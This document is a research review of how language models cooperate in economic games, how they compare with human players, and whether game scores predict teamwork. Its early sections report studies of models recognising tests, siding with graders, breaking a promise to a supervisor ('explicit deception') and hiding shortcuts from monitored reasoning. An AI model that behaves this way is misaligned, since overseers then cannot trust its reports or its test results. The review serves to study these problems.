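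*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 746 newer transcripts and 12 models. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The researchers used a fifth of the transcripts to pick the best questions for each model, then scored the model on all the transcripts, including that fifth, which slightly inflates the results. Part of the signal also comes from writing style. In a comparison of six models, all six rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use.

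Other evidence supports this. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger open models are better at detecting tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the internal activations of all six models studied distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones.

These studies measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked. How often it considers the question unprompted can move in the opposite direction. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. But spontaneous mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so counting only the mentions would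 have made the newer model seem less aware.

Results on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour are mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress its awareness of being tested. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios built to tempt it. Donnelly and colleagues list other studies in which the effect varied in size and direction between models, and one in which adding or removing statements of awareness barely changed the answers of open reasoning models. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that, during part of o3's training, the share of alignment-test samples containing a statement that the model was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In one of their environments, the model reasoned increasingly about oversight but misbehaved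 about as often at the end as at the start.

None of this measures how recognizing a test affects cooperation rates, though games may be especially easy to recognize as tests. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to print a special symbol in its answer whenever it judged that a prompt was a test. With no added instructions, the symbol appeared in 90.8% of answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and in none of the answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests used in safety testing. A payoff table with two lettered options looks much more like an MMLU question than a HarmBench request. Claude Opus 4.6 was both the best at spotting tests in *EvalDetectBench* and the most cooperative model in Affonso's games. This overlap in one model doesn't prove that recognizing tests increases cooperation, but it is a good reason to run the control on that model.

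To control for the model's awareness of being tested, researchers can place the same payoffs inside ordinary work, such as two coding agents dividing a limited computing budget, and compare the result with a version that announces a test. Telling the model that the situation is real is a weaker control, because the model may not believe it.

### Pleasing the grader

A model can recognise a test without caring about its score. Reinforcement learning rewards a model when an automated grader scores its output highly. In most training tasks the grader rewards what the developers want, so a model that pursues a high score behaves identically to one that pursues the developers' aims. Similarly, if a model assumes that whoever scores a game prefers cooperation, its cooperative play could be an attempt to score well.

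Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained them on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader prefers, say, double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones. The other learned the reverse. Let $R_1$ be how often the first copy uses double quotation marks and $R_2$ how often the second does. The measure of reward-seeking is the gap

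$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Each part of this design avoids a problem the researchers had run into. When the documents described only one party's preference, models inferred that other parties wanted the same thing, so a change in behaviour didn't show whom they were trying to please. When the preferences were in the prompt instead, a model in one transcript decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

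Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four stages of the o3 training run, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training went on, while gaps between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little. They then taught copies of an early and a late version that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish the task only by breaking the promise:

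| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty | Gap $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. The versions tested were intermediate ones that OpenAI had not put through safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that people used. The growth was weaker and less certain on two of the four main coding tests. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

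A version of this test for cooperation would use two copies of the model. One would be taught that graders reward the joint total and developers want each agent to maximise its own points. The other would be taught the reverse. If the model cooperates more when it believes graders reward the joint total, its apparent generosity depends on what it thinks will score well. A fixed tendency to cooperate would instead produce similar rates in both copies.

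### What written reasoning can settle

Reading what a model writes before it chooses sometimes reveals its motive, and seems much easier than other methods. In one late o3 transcript, the model wrote that the leadership wants honesty and that the grader would run tests, and it described its own plan as "explicit deception". Written reasoning can also show that a model has misread a payoff or recognised a textbook game.

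The absence of such statements is much weaker evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

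If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled, while the number it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. Someone who counted words would have reported a large improvement. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model, but a similar run supports Google's explanation. In that run, the grader couldn't see the model's reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

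Reasoning can omit motives even without any such accident. In the tests by Højmark and colleagues, two versions of o3 reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. At least 7% of transcripts therefore contained such an action without matching reasoning. *why do models task game* found that agents often misrepresented their work after writing nothing more revealing than a plan to summarise it.

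An improvement in both reasoning and behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. In one environment that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, a model had to decide whether to falsify a log. Between the end of o3's capabilities training and its release, reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to act well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing its reasons down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which.

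If a model writes that it is cooperating because cooperation is fair, that sentence is a hypothesis to test. A researcher can delete it, or replace it with a remark about what the grader wants, and let the model continue. If the choice doesn't change, the sentence probably didn't cause it. Reading the model's activations directly is not yet a dependable alternative. Donnelly and colleagues tried three families of methods on the model they had trained to signal when it recognized a test, and none consistently beat chance.

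### Measuring the parts of cooperation

Tilli concludes that toy dilemmas are weak evidence about how advanced agents will behave, and her argument adds a difficulty to those already described. Simple games are easy to score but far from real work. Making them more realistic brings in so many other demands that a researcher can no longer separate cooperativeness from general reasoning skill. Her alternative, measuring the component properties one at a time, covers five clusters:

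| Cluster | Some of its properties | How it might matter on a shared software project |
|---|---|---|
| Motivational drivers | Altruism, spite, impartiality, patience | An agent spends its own time fixing a partner's bug |
| Modelling itself and others | Predicting others, judging their trustworthiness, assumptions about strangers | An agent withholds results because it expects an unknown partner to misuse them |
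| Communication and commitments | Credibility, keeping promises, persuasion, deception | An agent runs the tests it promised, even after they become expensive |
| Norms | Recognising norms, following them, penalising those who break them | An agent objects when a partner changes shared code without review |
| Strategy | Goal-directedness, consistency, finding gains for everyone, resisting exploitation | An agent proposes a swap of tasks that saves both partners time |

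Tilli says that whether a property on the list is desirable depends on the agent's other properties and its setting. Persuasiveness, for example, can help agents reach a fair agreement or help one exploit another. Separating the properties lets a researcher test promise-keeping, for example, with dozens of different tasks, many of which need not look like tests, and check how much the results depend on reasoning skill.

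Her own main doubt is how much the approach depends on the way researchers specify the properties. If they leave out an important one or define it badly, earlier results may become obsolete. For example, one agent may follow norms only to avoid penalties, while another follows them regardless. If researchers give both agents the same score for compliance and later find that the difference matters, they can't recover it from the old data.

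The best reason to keep whole-scenario tests is that properties can combine in ways that can't be predicted from a list of them. Suppose two agents both keep every promise, but each assumes that strangers don't. Both would score well on trustworthiness, but on a joint project each might wait for the other to share its results first. Only a test with both agents would reveal the deadlock. Whole scenarios can also reveal a problem before anyone has thought of the property that causes it. Testing one property at a time also doesn't rule out other explanations for cooperative play, since a model can recognise a promise-keeping task as a test too.

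Tilli proposes using whole scenarios only to check predictions. Researchers would measure the agents' properties, predict what will happen when they interact, and then run the scenario. This approach seems right for explaining cooperation. But a company about to deploy a particular group of agents would benefit from knowing that they failed a realistic trial, even if nobody could yet explain why.

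### A model that cooperates in the last round

If a model knows that a prisoner's dilemma will last ten rounds and still cooperates in the last round 57% of the time, about as often as Claude Opus 4.6 did in Affonso's games, it may value cooperation. It may also have failed to reason backward from the known last round (backward induction).

A failure of backward induction would explain cooperation in round ten only if the model missed the first step, which is to notice that nobody can retaliate afterwards. Cooperating in the earlier rounds does not indicate such a failure if the partner plays tit for tat. With the standard payoffs, cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting earns 32 points against that partner, the most possible, while constant defection earns 14.

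A researcher could begin by giving the model the same record every time, nine rounds in which both players cooperated. This stops differences between opponents from affecting the result. She then changes one thing at a time:

| Follow-up condition | If the model values cooperation | If it overlooks what the last round means | If it misreads the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt adds that no round follows and the partner can't respond | Still cooperates | Defects | Still cooperates |
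| A single round, with no history | Still cooperates | Defects | Still cooperates |
| The prompt tells the model to maximise its own points | Defects | Still cooperates | Still cooperates |
| The partner is a program that reacts as before, but its points go to nobody | Defects | Still cooperates | Still cooperates |

The last two conditions test different things. A model strongly committed to cooperating might resist the instruction to maximise its own points, but it would have little reason to be generous to a program that gains nothing.

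With 100 differently worded games in each condition, a difference in cooperation rates of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be chance. A model might cooperate in 54% of games when the prompt spells out the ending, 48% when there is a single round, 6% when its goal is to earn points for itself, and 11% when the partner's points go to nobody. These results would mean that the model understands both the payoffs and the ending, and that it gives up the extra points mainly when somebody else benefits.

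A model optimizing for a grader's approval could produce the same four results, because it would also follow the instruction and might not expect credit for helping a program. To rule that out, the researcher would need to train two copies with opposite beliefs about what graders reward and repeat the original game. An outsider usually can't retrain a company's leading model, but can still move the game into realistic work and check whether the last-round cooperation persists. However, a model that expects graders everywhere would also keep cooperating there.

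## Comparison with human players

People often cooperate in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma too, so whether a model's 57% cooperation rate is remarkable depends partly on how often people cooperate in the same game. Some researchers compare models with people to show that models can stand in for them in experiments, which would avoid recruiting and paying participants. Others want a reference point for judging whether a model's cooperation rate is high or low.

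A model used in place of people has to behave like them. Suppose a town council wants to know whether fines would raise contributions to a shared fund, and tests this on models. The result is useful only if fines affect the models as they would affect residents.

A model's score doesn't have to match human results for them to serve as a reference point. A company may prefer a model that cooperates much more than people do, and the model's score can still accurately measure its tendency to cooperate. Matching people wouldn't make the score valid either. A program that ignores its partner and cooperates at random 40% of the time has the same rate as a group of people who average 40%, but its choices don't show how it treats a partner.

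The human reference point also has to come from a similar game with similar partners. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) puts average human cooperation in prisoner's dilemma experiments between 20% and 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time in Affonso's games, but those included other kinds of game, and its opponents mostly cooperated. People might also have exceeded 50% against such opponents. The human data also come from a narrow group, since most of the experiments behind these benchmarks used university participants in Europe, North America and Israel.

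### Four levels of match

A model can match people in its average cooperation rate, in how that rate changes over the rounds, in its response to treatments (conditions the experimenter varies, such as the partner or payoffs), and in its individual decision rules. Matching them in one of these ways doesn't guarantee matching them in another.

Suppose ten people and ten copies of a model each play ten rounds against a program that alternates between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection. Five of the people always cooperate and five always defect. Every copy of the model plays tit for tat.

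| | People | Copies of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average cooperation rate | 50% | 50% |
| Rate in each round | 50% throughout | 100% in odd rounds, 0% in even rounds |
| Rate if the partner always cooperates | 50% | 100% |
| Individual rules | Five always cooperate, five always defect | All ten play tit for tat |

The averages are the same, but no copy follows the same rule as any person. A researcher who used the copies to predict the effect of a fully cooperative partner would expect the rate to rise by 50 percentage points, but the people's rate wouldn't change.

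### Average rates

The closest match in averages comes from Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*. They used the Barcelona experiment that had sorted people into optimists, pessimists and other groups. It had 121 one-shot games, all with 10 points each for joint cooperation and 5 each for joint defection. The temptation payoff and the lone cooperator's payoff varied, which produced prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts, games of chicken and games where cooperating always pays. Three small open models played each game 20 times:

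| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people across games |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48.0% | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.8% | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.2% | 0.70 |
| Nash equilibrium | 50.0% | 0.78 |

The Nash equilibrium comes closest to the human average, but Llama better predicts which games people cooperate in. Llama's correlation with people is 0.89, and the equilibrium's is 0.78. Much of Llama's correlation could therefore come from any sensible response to the payoffs, and only the improvement over 0.78 is evidence that Llama captures something specifically human.

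When the researchers asked Llama for a one-letter answer, its cooperation looked almost random. The human pattern appeared only after they asked for step-by-step reasoning and had Qwen discard replies with logical errors. They had also rewritten the instructions repeatedly, for example to make clear that the aim wasn't to beat the other player. The 0.89 therefore applies to Llama combined with this procedure, and another researcher shouldn't expect it from simply asking Llama to choose.

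Most other comparisons of averages are less favourable. Bin Tareaf tested twelve open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, in societies of copies of one model. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, ten models cooperated at least 73% of the time and the other two at most 7%, so none fell in the human range. Playing against copies probably pushes rates to the extremes, because two reciprocators that start by cooperating will keep cooperating.

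The models matched human players more closely in the first round of a public goods game, where people contribute about half of their points. Eight of the eleven models with enough data came within ten percentage points of that share. But half is also an obvious number to pick, and two of the eight contributed exactly half in every run. That could reflect a preference for the midpoint as easily as a human-like balance between self-interest and the group's interest.

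### Change over rounds

People's contributions to a public good usually decline. In Bin Tareaf's benchmark they fall from about 50% of the starting sum to 15% by the tenth round. None of the eleven models ended at 15%. Seven contributed more at the end than at the start, three didn't change, and only Qwen3 32B declined, from 15% to nothing.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found the same with six sizes of Qwen 2.5 under 360 combinations of settings. People in the matching experiment had 20 tokens a round and contributed 0.91 fewer tokens with each successive round. The models' average contribution rose slightly from round to round at every size.

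Teo also asked the models how much they would contribute if the others gave a certain amount. For each extra token from the others, the largest model gave 0.47 to 0.70 more, depending on the temperature, which is close to the 0.5 to 0.7 given by people who cooperate conditionally. Its contributions still didn't fall as the game went on, and Teo concludes that models don't revise their beliefs during play.

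A simpler possible explanation is that both groups respond equally strongly to others, but their contributions follow different paths because players in one group give more when the others give nothing. Suppose each player contributes $a$ tokens plus a share $b$ of the others' average contribution in the previous round. If contributions start at 10 and $b$ is 0.6, they fall to 6 and then 3.6 when $a$ is 0, but stay at 10 when $a$ is 4.

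In other games, a model's cooperation over time can match people's more closely. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large prisoner's dilemma experiment in which each player has several neighbours and makes one choice that applies to all of them. They tried nine open models and kept Llama 4, whose average cooperation was closest to people's. Its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's did. Across four versions of the experiment, the two curves correlated at 0.44 to 0.62, but their changes from one round to the next correlated at only 0.15 to 0.36.

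Another test is whether models and people behave alike in a round they know is the last. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, told models that a prisoner's dilemma would last exactly ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in all ten. GPT-5 cooperated in the first nine and always defected in the last. In groups of people, cooperation typically drops partway in the last round. It would also drop partway, to 80%, in a group with equal numbers of the five models, although no single model shows a partial drop.

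### Response to treatments

People cooperate more when they expect to meet the same partner again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) used as its benchmark an experiment in which people cooperated 56.1% of the time over 100 rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. Most of the five small open models tested didn't show this pattern. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions, and Gemma 7B's cooperation fell only from 93% with a fixed partner to 88% with changing partners. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini cooperated more with changing partners, with Phi Mini rising from 28% to 50%. Phi Mini's average over the two versions was 39%, close to the human average of 42%, even though changing partners raised its cooperation and lowered people's.

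These results are weak evidence about any one model because each model played only one run of each version. Also, the "changing partner" was an agent without memory, so it couldn't retaliate, and a model that noticed this might reasonably have played differently.

The network experiment includes a similar treatment on a larger scale. People sat either on a grid, with four neighbours each, or in an uneven network, with between two and sixteen. In half of the conditions, the experimenters rewired the connections at random after every round. The last two columns give the standard deviation of individual players' cooperation rates, in percentage points:

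| Network | People's average | Llama 4's average | Spread among people | Spread among Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed | 36.8% | 29.1% | 17.0 | 6.9 |
| Grid, rewired | 29.2% | 23.8% | 20.9 | 4.7 |
| Uneven, fixed | 40.5% | 31.4% | 15.8 | 14.8 |
| Uneven, rewired | 32.2% | 36.1% | 20.9 | 8.9 |

Rewiring lowered people's cooperation by about eight points in both networks. It lowered Llama 4's by five points on the grid but raised it by five in the uneven network. A researcher who tested only the grid would have concluded that the model responds to changing partners roughly as people do.

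Pal and colleagues varied the chance that a game ends after each round from 1% to 50%. Both theory and experiments with people suggest that cooperation should fall as an early end becomes more likely. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 cooperated less in some situations, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B didn't change. However, neither Gemini's nor GPT-5's strategy was a Nash equilibrium at any of these probabilities, whereas Llama's was at all of them. Comparing models with people can therefore give a different result from testing for equilibrium, so a researcher who wants a reference point has to choose between human behaviour and game theory.

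Models can also respond in the same direction as people but much more strongly. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, had models play 20 rounds against scripted partners, following the design of an earlier study with people. They varied the partner's reputation, its strategy (generous or extortionate) and the emotions shown in a picture of its face. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated more with partners that had a good reputation, played generously or looked cooperative. The effect size for strategy was 0.18 in people and 0.32 to 0.96 in the models. For reputation, it was 0.02 in people and 0.14 to 0.66 in the models.

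This measure, partial eta squared, is the variance explained by a treatment divided by the sum of the explained and unexplained variance. If a treatment accounts for 100 units of variance and differences among people account for 400, the effect size is 0.2. If the same treatment moves a model's average just as far but differences among its runs account for only 25 units, the effect size is 0.8. Some of the gap may therefore arise because runs of one model are more alike than people are, not because the partner's strategy affects the model's behavior more.

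In other treatments, models respond differently from people. When people can pay to punish free riders, contributions usually rise. In Bin Tareaf's societies, the same option lowered final contributions in four of the nine models with enough data, so the town council's experiment with fines could have given the opposite of the right answer. In *Homo-Silicus*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2024) found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 didn't reproduce the fall in cooperation that Japanese students had shown as stakes rose. The models cooperated most in the first game they played, regardless of its stakes. Even so, the average cooperation of GPT-3.5 and Gemini across all stakes was about the same as the students' cooperation at the lowest stake.

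Models also reproduce simple effects more often than complicated ones outside games. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications of dozens of psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects but 46% to 63% of interactions, where one treatment changes the effect of another.

### Individual decision rules

In the Barcelona experiment, different groups of players produced nearly the same average cooperation rate in two games. The players were 20% optimists, 21% pessimists, 17% who always cooperated and 12% with no clear rule. The remaining 30% were "envious" and cooperated only when a lone cooperator would earn at least as much as the defecting partner. In a stag hunt, the optimists cooperate, along with the players who always do and about half of those with no rule, for a total of 43%. In chicken, pessimists replace the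 optimists and the total is 44%. A model that cooperated at random 43% of the time would closely match both averages without following any of the groups' rules. Cera Palatsi and colleagues chose to model only the population's pattern, so their results don't show whether Llama contains anything like these groups.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues compared individuals directly and found that the Llama 4 agents matched people much less closely at this level than they did on averages. In three of the four conditions, the agents' cooperation rates varied far less from one individual to another than people's did. As a baseline, the researchers simulated players who all decide whether to cooperate by tossing the same weighted coin, set to the human average. In at least two conditions, these simulated players reproduced the distribution of individual rates better than Llama 4 did. The baseline has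 a slight advantage because it is given the correct average, but a convincing substitute for people should still outperform it.

The agents' decision rules also differed from people's. A person's chance of cooperating depended on how many neighbours had just cooperated and on the person's own last move. Llama 4's choices also depended on its neighbours, but often more strongly. On the fixed grid, after defecting, it responded to its neighbours in the opposite direction from people. Replacing a fifth of the agents with ones that chose at random made some results more human-like, but the rules still differed substantially.

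Older models followed a harsher rule in simple repeated games. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 70B and two earlier OpenAI models. When a partner defected once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. This held under most changes of wording, and even when the prompt revealed what the partner would do. But when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 became more forgiving, as people do.

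Pal and colleagues measured the rules of newer models by asking each one 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each possible outcome of a round. Claude Sonnet 4 defected after a partner exploited it but cooperated again after mutual defection. GPT-4o cooperated only after mutual cooperation, so it was no more forgiving than GPT-4. This method measures a rule separately from the behaviour of particular opponents, and researchers could put the same questions to people.

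### When people play with models

Akata and colleagues also had 195 people play ten rounds of each of two games against GPT-4. In one version, GPT-4 predicted its partner's move before choosing its own. This slightly increased joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and made people more likely to think they were playing with a person. Nobody in the experiment actually played with a person, so it can't show whether GPT-4 plays as people would. Passing for a person over ten rounds is also easy, since the participants had only a series of choices to go on.

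In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with GPT-5.2 or with one another. A chat before the game raised people's cooperation with GPT-5.2 from 49% to 84%. When people could chat before every round, they cooperated with the model at least as much as with a person. However, they tended to reciprocate with people and to cooperate unconditionally with the model, so similar cooperation rates came from different strategies. Data on how people treat one another may therefore poorly predict how they will treat a model.

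### Newer models

The most detailed comparisons, those of time courses and decision rules, mostly use small or older open models, and there is less evidence on later commercial models. De Melo and colleagues also tested Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2. These models relied mainly on the partner's strategy and reputation, and used the partner's emotions only in some situations. Their behavior in the last round ranged from sustained cooperation to systematic defection. None of these studies covers the models that companies have released since.

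*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) argues that differences between people and models have persisted across model generations, and that models cooperate more than people in versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The differences do seem to persist, but their direction can change from one generation to the next. In Bin Tareaf's games, Qwen1.5 7B cooperated 7% of the time, which is below the human range, and its successor Qwen2.5 7B cooperated 100% of the time, which is above it.

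### Recall of published experiments

Models may also match people because they recall these experiments, many of which are in their training text. Such a match would do little to help a researcher predict the outcome of an experiment that nobody has run.

Bin Tareaf tested whether models repeat memorised human results in the ultimatum game, where people often reject offers below about a third of the money. He changed the rules so that a player who rejects an offer gets 40 of the 100 points. A player who wants the most points should now reject anything below 40, while one who repeats the usual human result would still accept 33 or 37. Qwen3 32B rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37, which Bin Tareaf interprets as a memorised boundary. But the same model showed no clear boundary between accepting and rejecting in the standard game, where memory should have had the most influence,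 so it may have just miscalculated. Only R1-Distill, the one model in the group trained to reason, began accepting at 40.

Other studies disagree about how much recall matters. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that some classic psychological effects appeared in models only when the prompt named the experiment. *CogGym* (2026) reports that some models could identify the papers behind a set of experiments, but that this ability didn't seem to affect how well their answers fitted the human data. This is only partly reassuring, because a model might absorb a typical result without being able to name the paper. *CogGym* also repeated 15 experiments with 521 new participants, whose averages explained 84% of the variation in the original human results. Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers explained 62%, so noise in the human data doesn't fully account for its shortfall.

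Cera Palatsi and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that Llama was recalling the Barcelona results. Models trained on similar text behaved very differently, and Llama also produced a regular pattern in 320 games that no one had played. Neither reason is decisive, because one model may have retained results that another didn't, and no one can tell whether the pattern matches human choices until people play those games. The researchers have publicly registered Llama's predictions and the design of an experiment to test them. If people's choices turn out closer to Llama's predictions than to the Nash equilibrium, memory of the published results alone couldn't explain the match.

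## Predicting teamwork from game scores

A model's game score can be useful even if it differs from every human result, as long as it predicts how the model behaves at work. To test this, a researcher compares game scores with a criterion, which is an outcome people already care about outside the games. Economists have run such tests on people for more than twenty years, and their results give some idea of how strong a relationship to expect in language models.

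### What games predict about people

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, invited 363 people to a laboratory at the London School of Economics on three days of one week. On the first day, participants filled in a questionnaire about their past good deeds. On the second, they played seven one-shot games, including dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. On the third, they did an unrelated task and left with £30 in notes and coins. Outside, a research assistant made one of five requests:

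| Request | People asked | Share who helped or gave |
|---|---|---|
| Carry two boxes to the basement | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a minute | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 48 | 50% |

The researchers calculated 48 correlations, pairing eight game decisions with each of the five responses and with all the donations pooled. Only one was statistically significant, at 0.54, between the amount a person sent in the trust game and their gift to the children's charity. Chance alone would produce two or three significant results. By contrast, two-thirds of the correlations between one game decision and another were significant. Agreement between games therefore doesn't guarantee that any of them predicts behaviour elsewhere.

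The study could easily have missed weak relationships. With 44 to 73 people per request, a correlation had to reach between 0.23 and 0.30 to be significant. The threshold was higher for decisions that only half the participants made. Pooling the donations of 180 people lowers it to about 0.15, but no game decision predicted the pooled donations either. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, a summary of the published version, reports one significant correlation in 40, and none after correcting for multiple tests.

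The published version, Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), *On the external validity of social preference games*, adds a meta-analysis of earlier studies. The average correlation between games and field behaviour was 0.14, so they shared about 2% of their variance. Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues (2020), in *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?*, note that the average was 0.27 in papers that reported significant correlations, which is still only 7% of the variance.

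Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, had already given reasons to expect weak results. They split the value that person $i$ gets from an action $a$ into a moral part and a financial part:

$$U_i = M_i(a, v, n, s) + W_i(a, v)$$

Here $v$ is the size of the stakes, $n$ is the strength of the social norm against the action, and $s$ is how closely others are watching. People in a laboratory are usually watched more closely and have less at stake than in ordinary life, so the same person may act more generously there. People also bring their own ideas about which norms apply, and those who volunteer for experiments may differ from those whose behaviour the researcher wants to predict.

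In List's laboratory experiments, sports-card dealers gave better cards to buyers who offered more money, although the rules didn't require it. At a card show, where the dealers didn't know that anyone was studying them, price had little relationship to quality when buyers couldn't check the cards or were unlikely to return. Outside the laboratory, the behaviour that had looked like fairness depended heavily on reputation. A language model that recognises a test is under scrutiny much as the dealers were in the laboratory.

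Later studies suggest that poor measurement explains part of the weak relationship. One decision in one game is a noisy measure of a person, and so is one chance to help with boxes. Haesevoets and colleagues gave 178 Belgian students eight payoff versions of each of three games and asked them about a wide range of real behaviour, such as donating and commuting. Combining the eight versions clearly improved predictions of this behaviour for the prisoner's dilemma and helped somewhat for a public goods game. A commons game, in which players take from a shared pool, predicted it poorly no matter how many versions the researchers combined.

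In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, Navarro-Martínez and Wang tracked people's daily helpful acts for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. The games predicted single acts poorly, but they predicted behavior much better as the researchers combined more acts and more rounds.

Prediction also improves when the game resembles the outcome. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) tested how well four versions of the dictator game predicted donations to a charity collector in a university square, using about 100 people per version. The correlation was 0.21 when the recipient was another student and about the same when the recipient was a charity. It rose to about 0.58 when participants had to earn the money first, and to 0.65 when they also had to give it to a collector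 in person. None of these changes improved the prediction of interest in volunteering. It seems a researcher can build a game that predicts one kind of behaviour well but reveals little about other kinds.

### Forty-one models at play and at work

The most direct test for language models is *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. Kumar and colleagues had 41 open-weight models (0.6 to 70 billion parameters) play six games and then work in teams on data analysis. In the games, ten copies of one model formed two groups of five. Each model played the standard version of each game 50 times. A model's average choice in each game became one of the six scores in its profile.

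The table gives the study's Nash and Pareto choices, with the payoff to each player if all ten make that choice:

| Game | What each player decides | Nash choice and payoff | Pareto choice and payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | Effort from 0 to 10; the lowest effort of the ten sets everyone's reward | 0 effort, 0 points | 10 effort, 10 points |
| Commons | How many of 100 shared tokens to take, up to 10; the remainder triples and all share it | Take 10, 10 points | Take 0, 30 points |
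| Commons with sanctions | The same, but players can then pay to penalise members of their own group | Take 10, 10 points | Take 0, 30 points |
| Collective risk | How much to pay in each round; if the total misses 100, everyone has a 50% chance of losing their savings | Pay 0, 50 points on average | Pay 1 a round, 90 points |
| O-Ring | How many units to withdraw from a shared pool, at a personal cost, to improve one's own work | Withdraw 0, 0 points | Withdraw 6, 14 points |
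| Public goods | How to divide 10 tokens between oneself, one's group and all ten players | Keep all, 10 points | Give all to the group, 20 points |

The collective-risk entry corrects Kumar and colleagues' fair share of 1.25 tokens a round. Ten players contributing that much for ten rounds would give 125 tokens, a quarter more than they need. The figure would be correct for eight players. The printed prompts also contain traces of an eight-player design, including a public goods prompt that lists "8 members" for a group of five. If the models saw that prompt, each token given to the group would have seemed to return 0.25 to the player who gave it instead of 0.40, making giving look less attractive than it was.

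In the second part of the study, four teams of two or three agents produced a scientific report from a synthetic dataset. One team described the data, the next built a statistical model, the third evaluated it and the last wrote the report. All agents in a run were copies of the same model. The tasks were to study animal populations, detect faults in industrial sensors, find medical biomarkers and map a natural resource. Because the researchers had generated the data, they knew which findings were correct.

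Each team shared one budget of between $0.50 and $10, and the researchers warned the agents in the prompts that the project would fail if the money ran out before the report was complete. They also varied the task, the team size, what the agents could see of the budget, and whether they prompted the agents to reason about one another's thinking. They sampled 3,473 combinations of model and condition and ran nearly all of them five times, for a total of 17,388 runs.

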